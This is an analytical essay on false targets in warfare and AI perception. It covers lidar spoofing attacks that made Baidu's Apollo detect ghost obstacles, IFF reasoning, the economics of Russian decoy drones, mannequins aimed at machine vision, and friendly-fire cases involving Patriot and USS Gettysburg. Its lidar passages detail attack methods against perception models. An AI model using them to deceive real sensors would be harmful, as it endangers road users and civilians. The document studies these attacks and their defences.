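Newdick and Rogoway wrote in *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (2026) that wreckage reported from Iran in September 2026 is the clearest evidence yet that US forces are using the decoy there. OSMP, an online catalogue of munition remains, also lists parts linked to the decoy in its entries for the war in Ukraine. The wreckage proves that a decoy came down in Iran, but not that any Iranian operator or software mistook it for a jet.

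Newdick and Rogoway link the decoys to spying on Iran's air defences. A crew that switches on its radar to follow a decoy reveals the radar's position and signal. In *Let's Talk About The U.S. Target Drone Iran Claims To Have Recovered*, Trevithick (2026) suggests a similar use for a US target drone that Iran said it had found intact. Kwik's classification does not cover this purpose, because the adversary gains from the defender's attention whether or not anyone shoots.

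### Ghost objects in lidar

Lidar times pulses of laser light in the same way. The sensor fires in many directions and records each reflection as a point. Together the points form a point cloud, a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings. Many self-driving cars rely on lidar, and the main published attacks concern cars, not weapons.

An adversary can add false points by firing another laser into the lidar sensor at the right moment. Changing the pulse's timing by 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 metres. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) could reliably place about 60 points within a strip 8 degrees wide. The method they built on could place at most 10.

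The researchers first injected false points without taking the detector into account. They combined laser signals measured indoors with lidar recordings from roads in Sunnyvale, California, and ran the result through Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They tried the measured signals unchanged, then from 100 directions around the car, and then 100 random shapes four to six metres away. Apollo did not detect an obstacle in any of these tests. A real car nearby can return as many as a thousand points over a much wider angle, so the false points did not resemble one.

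Cao and colleagues then optimised the points against Apollo's model, to which they had full access. Apollo divides the road into a grid. For each cell, the model estimates the chance that the cell belongs to an obstacle (its "objectness") and its confidence in the detection (its "positiveness"). The team minimised this loss:

L = Σ (1 − objectness × positiveness) × M

The sum covers every cell, and *M* gives most weight to cells near where the ghost should appear. As with YOLO's two scores, a high value for one is not enough. The team could only rotate the whole group of points around the sensor, move it nearer or farther, or stretch its height, whereas a patch-maker can choose the colour of every pixel. The calculation often got stuck on a poor arrangement, so they restarted it from many positions, which raised the average success rate from 18.9% to 43.3%. With 60 points, they succeeded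 in about 75% of attempts to create an obstacle two to eight metres ahead. Apollo classed every successful ghost as a vehicle, although the team had not aimed for that label.

In Apollo's simulator, a false obstacle made a car brake from 43 km/h to a stop within a second. The team did not test the attack on a moving car. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) explains that attacking a moving car is difficult because the adversary must aim precisely, match the timing of the scan and keep the laser on the sensor. As an alternative, it studies malware that is hidden inside the lidar and activated from a distance.

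Recent work has produced false targets at longer range, though in simulation. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted false cars and pedestrians 20 to 40 metres ahead in 400 recorded driving scenes, adding a matching image to the camera picture each time. The detector accepted 342 of them (85.5%). It reported 88% of the cars, with an average confidence of 0.75, and 83% of the pedestrians, with an average of 0.56. The median confidence for pedestrians was also 0.56, so raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 would have removed at least half of the false pedestrian reports, but probably some real pedestrians too.

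Khan and Hasan took their ghosts from a library of real cars and pedestrians in other scenes and edited them directly into the data. Their 85.5% shows what happens if an adversary manages to inject a nearly perfect copy. Cao and colleagues used only points that their laser could produce, so the 85.5% does not mean that lidar attacks have improved since 2019.

In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), Jin, Jiang and colleagues used electromagnetic interference instead of a laser to alter lidar data. In simulated and real-world experiments on five commercial lidars, they could inject points, remove them or switch the sensor off. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes using mirrors to create phantom obstacles. The mirrors redirect the lidar's own pulses, so the adversary needs no transmitter.

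False points can also disrupt a vehicle's estimate of its position. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that injects changing patterns of points into the lidars vehicles use to map their surroundings and locate themselves. The attack worked in cities and indoors, where earlier versions had often failed. A drone deceived this way could detect a real target but report the wrong coordinates, although the research covered navigation, not targeting. The paper's defence compares the lidar's position estimate with one from the vehicle's motion sensors, which a laser does not affect.

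### Why a missing reply does not prove an enemy

Armed forces use identification friend or foe (IFF) to avoid shooting at their own side. A radar station or fighter transmits a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder, a radio that recognises the signal, sends a coded reply. A valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. If no reply comes, the aircraft may be an enemy, an airliner without military equipment, or a friendly aircraft whose transponder is broken, switched off, set to an old code or blocked by the aircraft's own body.

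The meaning of silence therefore depends on how often friendly replies fail. If *f* friendly and *e* enemy aircraft fly through an area, and a share *q* of the friendly replies fail, then

P(enemy | no reply) = e / (e + qf)

If 100 friendly aircraft and five enemy aircraft are asked to identify themselves and 2% of friendly replies fail, two friends and five enemies stay silent, so a silent aircraft has a 71% chance of being an enemy. If the adversary jams the signal so that half of the friendly replies fail, 50 friends and five enemies stay silent, and the chance falls to 9%. An operator who still treats silence as hostile would be wrong about ten times for every time they were right. This example assumes that no enemy can forge a reply and that no civilian aircraft are present.

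Modern military systems encrypt the exchange of identification signals, which makes a friendly reply hard to forge but does not stop jamming from blocking a real one. By contrast, AIS, the system ships use to broadcast their identity and position, lacks authentication, so anyone can report a ship that does not exist.

In the Second World War, radar replies meant to identify friendly aircraft failed even without enemy interference. Britain's IFF (identification friend or foe) Mark II, which entered service in 1940, amplified each radar pulse and sent it back, so a friendly aircraft made a larger blip on the screen. As armed forces introduced radars on more frequencies, crews could not be sure that their sets would answer all of them. Mark III, the Allied standard from 1943, solved this by using a separate frequency for identification. The ADM-160 decoy uses the same principle as Mark II, but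 to deceive enemy radar operators.

Later in the war, Britain attacked the German equivalent. British night fighters carried a device called Perfectos, which sent the signal that triggered German transponders. The replies revealed the direction and distance of the German aircraft. The British wanted to find these aircraft, not to make German gunners fire on them, but Perfectos gave German crews a reason to switch off their transponders, and their own side's radars could then no longer recognise them as friendly.

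A model trained to combine radar tracks with IFF replies can make the operator's mistake too. If most silent aircraft in its training records were enemies, it may learn to treat silence as evidence of hostility. It would then make more errors when jamming began, even though nobody had tampered with it.

### What better training could cure

Training helps most when the sensor data contains evidence that the model ignores. In the 2019 experiment, Apollo reported one false obstacle made of 283 points, although the adversary had injected only 20. The rest were ordinary reflections from the road. Apollo had flattened the point cloud into a grid and lost much of the height information, so it grouped the road surface with the false points. A person looking at the original points would probably not have seen a car. Cao and colleagues proposed removing ground reflections, keeping more height information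 and retraining the model on examples of the attack.

A later redesign supports this approach. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports a spoofing attack that needed no inside knowledge and succeeded 80% of the time on average against existing models. A new model design, SVF, reduced the success rate to 2.3%. SVF would probably help less against the near-perfect copies that Khan and Hasan simulated, because those leave fewer differences for any model to find.

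Training cannot recover information that the sensor never received correctly. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes an attack that floods a lidar with pulses until its output is almost random. In the point cloud alone, the false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones, so training on more point clouds would not help. The sensor has to use information that the point cloud leaves out. It can vary the timing of its pulses unpredictably, or give them a "fingerprint" and reject returns that lack it.

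*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) tested a prototype chip using laser pulses of two strengths as a fingerprint. The researchers scanned a scene while another laser attacked the sensor, then used the pulse strengths to filter out false returns. They did this after the scan, as the chip did not yet filter in real time. Without the filter, every measurement failed and a pedestrian 40 metres away disappeared from the point cloud. With it, 73% of measurements survived. This attack hid a person rather than creating a false one, but filtering out false pulses should also make false targets harder to create.

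Unpredictable pulses give a radar less protection against a decoy that copies each pulse as it arrives. The decoy cannot transmit early to make a false aircraft appear nearer than itself, but it can still make one appear at its own position or farther away. Training could help if the defender has recordings of decoys and the imitation is imperfect, such as when the false engine flicker does not match the aircraft's speed. A model could also learn to recognize a Luneburg lens by the absence of engine flicker, which the lens cannot produce. Training cannot teach a model to tell whether a silent aircraft is friendly if silence is the only evidence. Engineers can instead train it to report "unknown" rather than "hostile", which leaves the decision to someone with other information.

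## Do false targets make a force waste its weapons?

The best evidence comes from the air war over Ukraine. Since 2024, Russia has mixed its armed drones with cheap unarmed ones that carry radar reflectors to look the same to the defenders. Kwik's classification would call these agnostic false positives, since Russia only wants the defenders to shoot at something other than the armed drones. Because the decoys deceive radars and the crews who read them, they show what false targets can do in war, but not how often an AI detector would mistake one for a real target.

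### Russia's decoy drones

The armed drone is usually a Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia also builds under the name Geran. It flies into its target with about 50 kg of explosives. A person familiar with Russian drone production told the Associated Press for its November 2024 investigation, *Operation False Target*, that Russia came up with the decoy plan in late 2022. By the time of the investigation, a factory at Alabuga in Tatarstan was building about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day. A Ukrainian sharpshooter said one decoy he had seen was stuffed with rags and foam.

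An armed Shahed costs $50,000 to $70,000, while a Gerbera, the most common decoy, costs $2,000 to $3,000, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026). Édouard Maurin's *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026) gives a looser figure of under $10,000 for the Gerbera and a wooden decoy called Parodiya. Maurin served in a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine and later founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in showing that they are worth their cost.

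Decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia launched at Ukraine in late 2024. Romanenko (2025), in *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*, quotes the Air Force's spokesman, Colonel Yurii Ihnat, as saying in February 2025 that the drones were split evenly between decoys and strike drones. That October he put decoys at 40%, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 5,131 launches in December 2025, of which 3,065 were strike drones, which again leaves about 40% as decoys. In February 2026 the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, in its monthly monitor of the air war, put Shahed types at around 63% and described the rest as largely Gerberas.

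The share of decoys tends to rise in the largest raids. Russia launched 728 drones on the night of 9 July 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Occupiers increase drone attacks using decoys* (2025). *There were about 300 "Shaheds" today, rest are decoy UAVs* (2025) reports Ihnat's statement that only a little over 300 of them were Shaheds, which would make nearly 60% decoys. All these figures depend on Ukrainian officials, whose crews often learn what a drone carried only after it comes down. The nightly counts of strike drones in Anokhin's analysis are round numbers such as 270, 300 and 400, so they are probably estimates.

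Ihnat told the Associated Press that an incoming drone is "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude. The radar correctly detects an object but doesn't show whether it is armed, so Ukraine tries to jam or shoot down everything.

That policy makes sense as long as shots are cheap enough. Let *a* be the armed share of the drones, *k* the chance that a shot brings one down, and *D* the damage that an armed drone would do if nobody stopped it. The expected value of a shot is

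k × a × D

Suppose a shot works 80% of the time and an armed drone would do $1 million of damage. If every drone is armed, a shot prevents $800,000 of damage on average, so firing a $500,000 missile makes sense. If 40% of the drones are decoys, the average falls to $480,000, and on cost alone the commander should hold fire. The decoys then protect the armed drones without drawing any missiles. If an interceptor costs only $2,500, the commander should fire in both cases.

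### The exchange ratio

Analysts usually judge a decoy by how much the defender spends on it compared with what it cost to build. If *p* is the probability that the defender engages the decoy, *c*ᵢ the cost of the interceptor and *c*ₔ the cost of the decoy, the exchange ratio is

E = p × cᵢ / cₔ

If the defender spends more per decoy than the decoy costs, the ratio is above 1 and favours the side that sent the decoy. Suppose each decoy costs $10,000 and the defender fires one interceptor at half of them. If an interceptor costs $500,000, the defender spends an average of $250,000 per decoy, a ratio of 25 to 1. If it costs $2,500, the average is $1,250, a ratio of 0.125 to 1, so the side sending decoys spends eight times as much as the defender. The two sides break even when an interceptor costs $20,000.

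The result depends heavily on the assumed price of the decoy. The second column below uses the middle of Frontliner's price range for a Gerbera and assumes that the defender always fires. The $4 million interceptor price comes from *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026), where it is the top of the range for shooting down one of Russia's newer jet-powered drones.

| Interceptor cost | $10,000 decoy, engaged half the time | $2,500 decoy, always engaged |
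|---|---|---|
| $4,000,000 | 200 | 1,600 |
| $500,000 | 25 | 200 |
| $2,500 | 0.125 | 1 |

A cheap interceptor therefore doesn't guarantee that the defender spends less than the deceiver. One interceptor costs as much as the cheaper decoy, so if each kill takes two interceptors on average, the defender spends twice as much as the deceiver.

Cheap armed drones can also make a force use up its expensive missiles, without any deception. Livingstone (2026), in *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*, reports that the United States and its allies used up billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days before asking Ukraine for help. An expensive missile may still be worth its price if it stops an armed drone, but hitting a decoy prevents no damage.

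### Armed drones that get through

The exchange ratio also leaves out limits on supply. During a raid, a force can't buy more interceptors and has only those in its launchers. Suppose a city has 60 interceptors that never miss, and 60 armed drones approach. The defenders stop them all. If 40 decoys fly with the armed drones and the defenders can't tell them apart, the 60 shots are spread over 100 drones. On average, they hit 36 armed drones and 24 decoys, and 24 armed drones get through. At $2,500 each, the decoys cost Russia $100,000, and the damage from those 24 armed drones could far exceed the price of the wasted interceptors.

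Decoys also make official interception rates look better than they are. If 100 drones approach, 60 of them armed, and the defenders stop 90, the reported rate is 90%. If all ten that got through were armed, the defenders stopped only 50 of the 60 armed drones, or 83%.

It is harder to show that the decoys have helped Russia's drones hit their targets. Anokhin counts 886 hits in December 2025, or 17% of all launches and 29% of the strike drones. In the biggest raids, where the share of decoys was usually higher, a smaller share of the strike drones hit. On the night of 26 December Russia launched 519 drones, 300 of them strike drones, and made 25 hits, or 8% of the strike drones. In some attacks with only 100 to 200 drones, 70 to 80% of the strike drones hit something.

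That doesn't mean the decoys backfired. Many small attacks hit places near the front or the border, a short flight for drones, while large raids went deep into Ukraine. Russia also used the large raids to exhaust air defences before much more expensive missiles arrived, and Anokhin considers this more important than the drones' own hits. A fair test would compare similar raids with and without decoys, but the monthly totals don't allow that comparison.

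The missile figures from the summer of 2026 don't settle the question either. In *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII*, Welsch (2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 93 to 96% of the drones in three major strikes in June and July. In the last of them, on 6 July, it stopped none of the ballistic missiles, which he takes as a sign of a critical shortage of interceptor missiles. Frontliner attributes the shortage of PAC-3 missiles, which the US Patriot system fires at ballistic missiles, to limited production. The manufacturer can make up to 52 a month, while Russia fires more than 100 ballistic missiles a month at Ukraine, so Ukraine would probably have run short even without Russian decoys.

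### Cheap interceptors and Russia's reply

Ukraine responded mainly by using cheaper interceptors. The Sting, a drone that chases and destroys other drones, costs $2,500 according to Maurin. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones flew nearly 55% more combat sorties in March 2026 than in February, and that by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types. Ukraine also builds its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defences.

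Russia then turned to faster, jet-powered drones. It launched about 350 in June, 1,500 in July and more than 4,000 in October, when it also launched 4,740 propeller-driven drones, according to Air Force figures that Rushton (2026) reports in *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*. Faster drones can leave Ukraine's mobile gun crews as little as six seconds to react, down from about a minute, according to Katola (2026) in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*. In *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, Welsch (2026) finds that Ukraine's average interception rate for drones fell from 90.1% in June to 86.8% in July, mainly because of the faster models.

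By late November the slow drones had become a smaller problem than the jet drones. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 255 jet drones escaped being shot down that week, while roughly 70 drones of all other types got past the defences. Russia gained much less from making Ukraine shoot at slow decoys once Ukraine had cheap interceptors, but decoys could still use up interceptors that a crew needed for an armed drone.

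Russia has also put a warhead on the decoy. Ukraine's military intelligence agency examined wreckage of an enlarged version, the Gerbera-2, and found that it carries 25 kg of explosives and can fly 1,200 km. Rushton reports that one turned up with its warhead on Poland's Baltic coast in September 2026. Ihnat warned in 2025 that some ordinary decoys carry explosives.

Armed decoys complicate any plan to let software sort the drones. An expert quoted by CEPA, a Washington research institute, expects that machine learning could eventually separate decoys from armed drones by their size, engine sound and flight pattern. Suppose such a model learned to recognise Gerberas perfectly and Ukraine stopped shooting at them. If Russia then armed one Gerbera in ten, the model would still identify the type of drone correctly, but Ukraine could no longer safely ignore Gerberas and would have to shoot at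 all of them again.

### Dummies meant for machine vision

In late 2026, reports described Russian ground decoys meant to deceive AI. *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026), describes false firing positions staffed by mannequins in occupied territory as an attempt to distract Ukrainian drones that use machine vision. *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reports that an AI system could mistake a mannequin for a soldier and waste ammunition on it, but neither report establishes that this has happened.

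A mannequin in uniform is an ordinary decoy, not an adversarial input, so it might fool both a detector and a person watching grainy video. Showing that the AI was fooled would require a recording of the drone's detections with the mannequin labelled "soldier", and evidence that the software, not a pilot, then triggered the attack.

Defense Express's *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (2026) describes another recent case, in which soldiers of Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found a dummy launcher at a Russian position. When Russian artillery fires, Ukraine's human drone operators search for the weapon responsible. They may first find a dummy that the Russians have left in view, while the real weapon sits nearby under much better camouflage. The brigade's spokesman said Russian troops had also disguised a wrecked tank as the one that had been firing.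 If the operators stop searching once they find the dummy, the dummy protects the real weapon even before drawing fire.

The brigade published a video of the dummy launcher, so its soldiers had recognised it as a dummy. Dummies that work are less likely to appear in such videos, because the attacker may believe it destroyed a real weapon. Judging how often dummies succeed from published examples is therefore risky.

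Maurin argues that armies should now aim their deception at the whole automated chain of sensors and software as well as at the enemy commander. He describes the effect on automated classifiers as his proposal, "not an observed result". He also expects a model to recognise a false signature once engineers have trained it on confirmed examples, so a decoy may work best the first time an enemy sees it. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, describes deception as an emerging primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the U.S. Army's new concept of operations.

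### Kosovo and Ukraine's wooden launchers

Armies have long used dummies to draw fire and disagreed about the results. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Yugoslav forces set out dummy tanks, guns and bridges. US officials said at the end of the war that NATO had destroyed about 120 tanks. A NATO study that September reduced the figure to 93. In May 2000, Newsweek reported that US Air Force investigators who searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter had confirmed only 14 destroyed tanks. NATO commanders defended the higher count and argued that Yugoslav forces had removed wrecks.

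The gap between 120 and 14 shows how poorly pilots and analysts could judge a strike from the air. People often cite it as proof that the dummies worked, but it doesn't measure how many bombs hit dummies. The gap could also come from pilots missing real tanks, hitting tanks that were already wrecked, or reporting the same tank as another pilot.

In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine's wooden copies of HIMARS, a truck-mounted US rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drones spotted the copies and passed their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired the missiles. The count came from unnamed Ukrainian officials, who had reason to publicize a success. An American diplomat told the newspaper that Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. This gives the account some indirect support, although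 Russia could have exaggerated its hits even without decoys.

If the figure is right, the exchange heavily favoured Ukraine, because a long-range Kalibr cruise missile costs far more than a wooden model on a truck. The case also shows why a dummy should copy something valuable, since a Russian commander would hardly have fired a Kalibr at an ordinary lorry.

### Attention, positions and trust

A false target can tie up a force's resources even when nobody fires. Suppose a detector produces 30 possible targets an hour and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each one, which fills one person's hour. If an adversary adds 60 false targets an hour, the force needs two more reviewers. With only one reviewer, the time for each check drops to 40 seconds, including checks of real targets. Maurin suggests that even a decoy that software eventually rejects may first take up analysts' time or computing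 capacity, though he describes this as a hypothesis.

Civilians also lose time. The Associated Press reported that the Kyiv region spent 20 hours under air alert during the first weekend of November 2024, when dozens of decoys were arriving.

A defender who reacts to a decoy also reveals where its weapons are. Some Russian decoys carry a camera that sends live video, so a crew that shoots one down may give away its position. Andriy Kovalenko, a Ukrainian official who monitors disinformation, said in Ukrinform's *Enemy now using more decoy drones than Shaheds* that Russia uses the drones to locate fire teams, missile systems and radars. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) reports that some drones carry reconnaissance equipment that helps pinpoint radar stations. Cheap interceptors don't solve this problem, because the crew still has to detect and respond to the decoy.

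At Pokrovsk in January 2025, Maurin saw how much a reaction can reveal. His unit did not know who held a trench that its men were due to occupy the next day, so he made a fake radio call for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to check the trench, with an unarmed third person who was apparently a prisoner. The call, which cost nothing and drew no fire, showed that Russian forces held the position and were listening to Ukrainian radio.

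Loss of trust could be the most damaging effect, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Suppose a detector raises ten alarms a day and eight are real. If an adversary adds 30 false ones, the share of alarms that are real falls from 80% to 20%. The detector still finds real targets as well as before, but its users may start to ignore it, demand extra checks or switch it off. If they switch it off, the adversary no longer has to hide from it.

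There is no well-documented real case of an army giving up an AI targeting system that otherwise worked because of an enemy's false targets. The clearest example is the Lieber Institute's fictional turtle story, in which an army retires its sentry guns for this reason.

Ukrainian crews, by contrast, have known since 2024 that a large share of the points on their radars are decoys, but they have kept using the radars and changed what they fire. They had little choice, since armed drones arrive in the same raids and nothing else could replace the radars. The army in the Lieber Institute's story, however, could put human sentries back at the checkpoints. A force is more likely to abandon a system when it has another way to do the job. This is true of many AI targeting tools, because they speed up work that analysts used to do by hand.

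## Has an enemy ever tricked a force into striking civilians or its own side?

Enemies have redirected strikes onto civilians by deceiving people, but there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone doing so by deceiving an AI targeting system. Britain did this to Germany in 1944 with false reports from double agents. In Afghanistan, local rivals allegedly gave US forces false tips that led to strikes on civilians. US and allied forces have also shot down friendly aircraft since 2003, apparently through their own errors. Enemy attacks were under way or expected in the best-known cases, but no published account describes the enemy tricking anyone into firing.

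### Britain's false reports about the V-weapons

In June 1944, Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs, which were small pilotless jets, at London. Crews in northern France set each bomb's distance before launch and could not see where it landed. The Germans aimed at Tower Bridge, but on average the bombs fell a few miles short, in south-east London. To correct their aim, the Germans asked their agents in Britain to report where and when the bombs landed, but those agents were controlled by MI5, the British security service.

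R. V. Jones, a scientist in British intelligence, proposed combining true details into a false report. Suppose one bomb falls short in Dulwich at two o'clock, and another flies too far and lands in Hampstead at three. The agent reports a bomb in Hampstead at two. The Germans look up the two o'clock bomb in their launch records, conclude that it overshot, and set the next ones to fly a shorter distance, so they land even farther short of central London. German aerial photographs of Hampstead would show real damage, which would support the lie.

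The people who ran this deception later described it, Jones in his memoir *Most Secret War* and J. C. Masterman, who chaired the committee in charge of the double agents, in *The Double-Cross System*. According to Jones, some V-1s carried radio transmitters whose signals correctly showed that the bombs were falling short. The Germans trusted their agents and assumed that the radio measurements were wrong.

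The effect of the false reports is harder to establish. The V-1s were already falling short before the first false report, so the agents may mainly have stopped the Germans from correcting the error. Masterman made a stronger claim for the V-2, the ballistic rocket that followed, writing that its average point of impact moved east about two miles a week for four weeks in early 1945. Both men were describing their own success, and other things also affected where the weapons fell.

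Moving the bombs away from the crowded centre probably saved lives overall, but it increased the danger in the southern and eastern suburbs. Herbert Morrison, the home secretary, objected that the government had no right to decide who would be hit. Britain influenced which civilians died, but it did not trick Germany into attacking civilians, because Germany was already bombing a city full of them. In Kwik's classification this is an agnostic false positive.

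### Tips from rivals in Afghanistan

On the night of 20 December 2001, US aircraft attacked a convoy in eastern Afghanistan. Survivors said it was taking tribal elders to Kabul for the inauguration of Hamid Karzai, the country's new interim leader. About 65 people died, according to Afghan accounts. Survivors told reporters that a local warlord had blocked the main road, forcing the convoy onto a mountain route, and then told the Americans it was carrying Taliban or al-Qaeda fighters.

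The Pentagon stood by the strike, saying that enemy leaders had been travelling in the convoy and that someone had fired missiles at the aircraft. The warlord had a motive to deceive, but his accusers, many of whom were his political opponents, also had a motive to blame him. Reporters interviewed survivors and local officials, but no public inquiry has established who supplied the intelligence, so the deception remains an allegation.

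The evidence is fuller for Azizabad, a village in western Afghanistan that US and Afghan forces raided in August 2008 while looking for a Taliban commander. Villagers had gathered for a ceremony in memory of a local leader, and they said a rival of his family had given the Americans false information. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan found convincing evidence that about 90 civilians had died, 60 of them children. The US military at first reported killing 30 militants.

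After video of the bodies emerged, the US military sent a general to investigate again. He concluded that the raid had killed 33 civilians and 22 insurgents and was based on credible intelligence. Afghan authorities disputed the death toll and blamed a false tip. Press reports said that an Afghan court sentenced a man to death in 2009 for supplying it. The verdict supports the villagers' account, but it doesn't show how US forces checked the tip or what else they relied on.

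If these accounts are right, the informants used US aircraft to kill their own rivals and were not fighting for the Taliban. Kwik's classification is based on two sides, a deployer and an adversary, so it does not quite cover a supposed friend who deceives the deployer for private reasons.

A false tip also has an advantage over a printed patch, because the informant can name both the place and the kind of target. DPatch had trouble controlling both at once. Cameras over either site would have shown real vehicles or people, and a detector could have labelled them all correctly without exposing the lie, because the lie was about who they were.

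### Patriot in 2003

During the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot air-defence system repeatedly misclassified friendly aircraft as missiles. Its software classifies each object the radar tracks by comparing the object's movement with preset criteria. The mistakes came from these fixed rules and from the crews who relied on them, not from a trained model of the kind that adversarial patches attack.

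Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that Patriot destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, shot down two coalition aircraft and targeted a third. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), drawing on an investigation by the television programme 60 Minutes, reports that forces used the system 12 times and that three of those uses, the same incidents, were attacks on friendly targets.

The first loss came on the night of 22 March 2003, when a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado near its base and killed both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, so they fired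 in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

In a written statement to Parliament, Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, said no single cause was to blame. Contributing factors included the failure of the Tornado's IFF, the wide criteria Patriot's software used to identify anti-radiation missiles, and rules of engagement that did too little to protect friendly aircraft. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the inquiry suspected a power failure in the IFF equipment, which the Tornado's crew had thought was working normally. The battery was also operating on its own, without its full communications equipment.

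The battery should have had a second way to identify the Tornado. According to SpaceWar's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown*, all coalition aircraft used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code called Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the codes the battery needed to receive it. Loading them would have helped only if the Tornado could still transmit Mode 1, which a complete power failure would have prevented.

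Patriot's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. According to The Cove, a professional education site run by the Australian Army, the system analysed speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, among other things. The site's lesson is that automatic systems work within the limits people give them. Aircraft normally launch anti-radiation missiles, and no Iraqi aircraft were flying, so a crew or program that took this into account would have had good reason to doubt the classification. The Cove says three minutes passed between the false classification and the Tornado's destruction, which left some time to check, but the battery had few ways to do so.

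On 24 March a Patriot battery treated a US F-16 south of the Iraqi city of Najaf as an enemy and locked its radar onto it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The pilot treated the battery as an enemy too and hit its radar with a missile.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. A military investigation found that operators at two Patriot batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The military took more than 20 months to release the findings.

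### Missiles that did not exist

Some of Patriot's false tracks did not correspond to any aircraft. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot unit, as saying that "ghost" missiles appeared on the radars hundreds of times before and during the invasion. Soldiers tried to check with other batteries by mobile phone, but the phones often failed. Riggs also said that the system sometimes identified real US aircraft as incoming ballistic missiles.

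The most detailed public explanation of the ghosts blames other Patriot radars. In Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, the physicist Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology considers two similar radars tracking one aircraft. The first radar may receive an echo of the second radar's pulse and treat it as its own. It then calculates the wrong distance, because it assumes that the pulse left at a different time and from a different place. The extra path is

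dL = c × dt + dR

where *c* is the speed of light, *dt* is how much later the second radar transmits, and *dR* is how much farther it is from the aircraft. A radar halves the path to get the distance, so the ghost appears dL/2 beyond the real aircraft. If the second radar transmits 100 microseconds later and is 10 km farther away, the extra path is 40 km and the ghost appears 20 km behind the aircraft. If the gap between the two pulses then shrinks by 10 microseconds every second, the ghost rushes towards the radar at about 1.5 km per second, which is a plausible speed for a short-range ballistic missile.

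Postol was guessing, as his title makes clear. His guess fits the involvement of two batteries in White's death, but their involvement does not prove that a ghost led to it. An official report summarised by the Arms Control Association gives the general idea some support. It found that so many electronic systems were operating close together that their signals interfered with each other, and that this could have contributed to the shooting down of a US fighter. Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, had also needed to send engineers to repair radars that kept breaking down in the desert until two days before the invasion.

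None of these accounts attributes the ghosts to Iraq. But an active decoy works in much the same way, by sending a pulse whose arrival time makes the radar calculate a false distance. If interference between US radars could create ghosts, an enemy with the right transmitter might be able to create them deliberately.

### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea. The jet had been refuelling other aircraft and was coming in to land. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the jet's two crew members watched the missile climb and assumed it was chasing a Houthi weapon, then ejected when they saw it turn towards them. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18. All four aviators survived.

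The carrier's group had launched its first attack on the Houthis in Yemen hours earlier. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected, and the crew mistook the returning jets for more of those missiles.

Several things that should have corrected the mistake failed at about the same time. Citing the Navy's investigation, TWZ reports that the cruiser's IFF had been breaking down intermittently and that the sailors on duty did not know it wasn't working. Link 16, the data link through which US forces share the positions of aircraft, kept dropping out. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar. The IFF software fault also affected other ships, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing weaknesses in the Aegis combat system, which these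 ships use to track and engage targets.

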